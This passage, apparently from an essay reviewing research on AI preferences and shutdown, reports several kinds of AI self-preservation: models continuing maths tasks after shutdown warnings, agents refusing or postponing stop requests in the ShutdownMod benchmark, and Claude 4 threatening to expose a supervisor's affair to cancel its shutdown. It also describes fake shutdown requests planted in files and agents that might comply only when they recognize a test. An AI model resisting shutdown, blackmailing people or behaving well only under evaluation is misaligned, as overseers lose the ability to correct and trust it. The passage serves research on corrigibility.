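| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues describe failures as intransitive preferences, but some could have other causes. A drop from 95% to 90% counts as a failure even though the model still clearly favours the outcome. An agent with a preferential gap between an alternative and all seven versions could also fail, because its arbitrary choices would make the percentages go up and down. The models' answers were usually decisive, which makes random picking less likely, but a model with a gap can also choose by an arbitrary rule that gives the same answer every time.

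### Do fitted utilities guide behaviour?

A utility function fitted to a model's answers matters for the theorems only if it also describes what the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

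Judges who didn't know about the promised outcomes preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could do better work, since entries written after an instruction to make a special effort won 76.8% of their comparisons. Entries written for a sponsor who would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor, so promised outcomes could make a difference.

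One explanation is that the models' choices between outcomes don't reflect goals they act on. Another is that the models didn't take the sponsor seriously, or were trained to work equally well for any acceptable cause. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't rule out stronger incentives in agents that can bring about the outcomes themselves.

Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preferences would be reversed, and found that larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. Soares and colleagues expected rational agents to have this attitude toward correction. But this result also comes from the models' answers, and as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the models would act to prevent such changes.

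### Random and systematic errors

Much of the concern about shutdown is that a capable agent will steadily pursue the wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models' mistakes look like that, or whether they are more like accidents. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of a model's squared error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same squared error, but its average answer is right, so all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

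The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, and measured what share of the models' error came from variance. The share was larger when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder tasks take longer, but the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task.

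The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions and tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers predict that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failure will more often resemble an industrial accident than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

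Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even as a model's answers become more consistent. If bias² falls from 5 to 0.2 and variance falls from 5 to 0.8, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. Error correction can also reduce variance. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again.

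Error-incoherence also differs from the incoherence that makes an agent vulnerable to money pumps. The taxi agent has circular preferences, but its behaviour has no variance because it does the same thing every time. An expected utility maximizer that tosses a coin between equally good options has high variance but violates no axiom. The study is therefore relevant to whether advanced agents will behave like steady maximizers, but it does not test the axioms.

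Measuring bias also requires a known right answer, so the method can't detect a hidden goal. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks rewarded roughly the right things. They worry that when developers reward the wrong thing, bias toward it will dominate as models become more capable.

### Models that kept working

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested shutdown more directly, in an experiment that Thorstad describes. Thirteen models solved a series of maths problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a warning that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

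The models had been told to finish the problems and had no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt them. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task reduced its resistance to 67%, and telling it to put shutdown above everything else reduced it to 2%.

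Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then clarified the strengthened request for three leading models. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared when they explained that complying meant continuing to run the command for the next problem. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them and that they would be wiped. A model that wanted to survive would have had more reason to resist in that case, so conflicting or unclear instructions seem a better explanation of the original behaviour.

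These results bear on two assumptions behind Thornley's First Theorem: that an agent prefers running to shutting down, and that it doesn't care whether it has interfered with its button. If clearer instructions are enough to make a model stop, the model may be more like Thorstad's obedient dog. But the models had little to lose by stopping. Thorstad also points out that the results come from a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4.

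### ShutdownMod

A model may also ignore a shutdown request because it doubts that the request is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models a way to check. They took a record of an agent at work, cut it off at some point, and added a request to stop. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for verification of the request's digital signature. It failed the test if it postponed, refused or carried on working.

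The researchers tested seven recent models on 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and on 50 recorded sessions with real developers. Six kinds of request and ten interruption points brought the total to 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in the recorded sessions.

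In a smaller set of tests, the researchers removed the signature check. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files and data that the agents read while working, where the right response was to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stopped by a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
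| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored many unverified requests to stop but obeyed every one when it had a way to check them, so its apparent resistance was probably caution. Gemini obeyed most requests with or without a way to check them, so nearly anyone who could add text to its input could stop it.

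Doubts about authority don't explain all of the non-compliance. In the real sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after a check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that they wanted to finish the task first. After receiving a message that most of the computing budget was gone and that it should stop, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

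All three sets of tests had the fewest failures when the message said the task had been cancelled. We would expect this of an agent that keeps running only to complete its task, since cancellation leaves it nothing to finish. But the models' stated reasons may not be the real ones, and about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench Verified included no reason.

The theorems about shutdown mostly concern what an agent does before anyone presses the button. ShutdownMod starts after the shutdown request has arrived, so an agent that manipulated its user into never making one would get a perfect score. An Anthropic experiment that Thorstad also describes examined the earlier stage. Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Thornley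 calls this kind of action Prevent. One contrived scenario can't show how often a model would choose it, or whether the model met the theorem's premises.

Biyani and colleagues also tested only goals that the models received as part of a task. A model that had acquired its own goal in training might be more likely to resist. Each test recorded only the model's immediate response, and in the benchmark tests the researchers blocked any commands the model tried to run. The tests therefore did not show whether a more capable agent could have kept itself running.

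Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. The researchers asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average was about 0.95 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.79 for the tests based on real sessions. Transcripts of ordinary use averaged about 0.81, so the tests based on real sessions were fairly convincing by this measure. However, these estimates don't show what the tested models themselves suspected. An agent that would resist only when it had a good chance of success could comply in every test it recognized and get the same score as an agent that always obeys.
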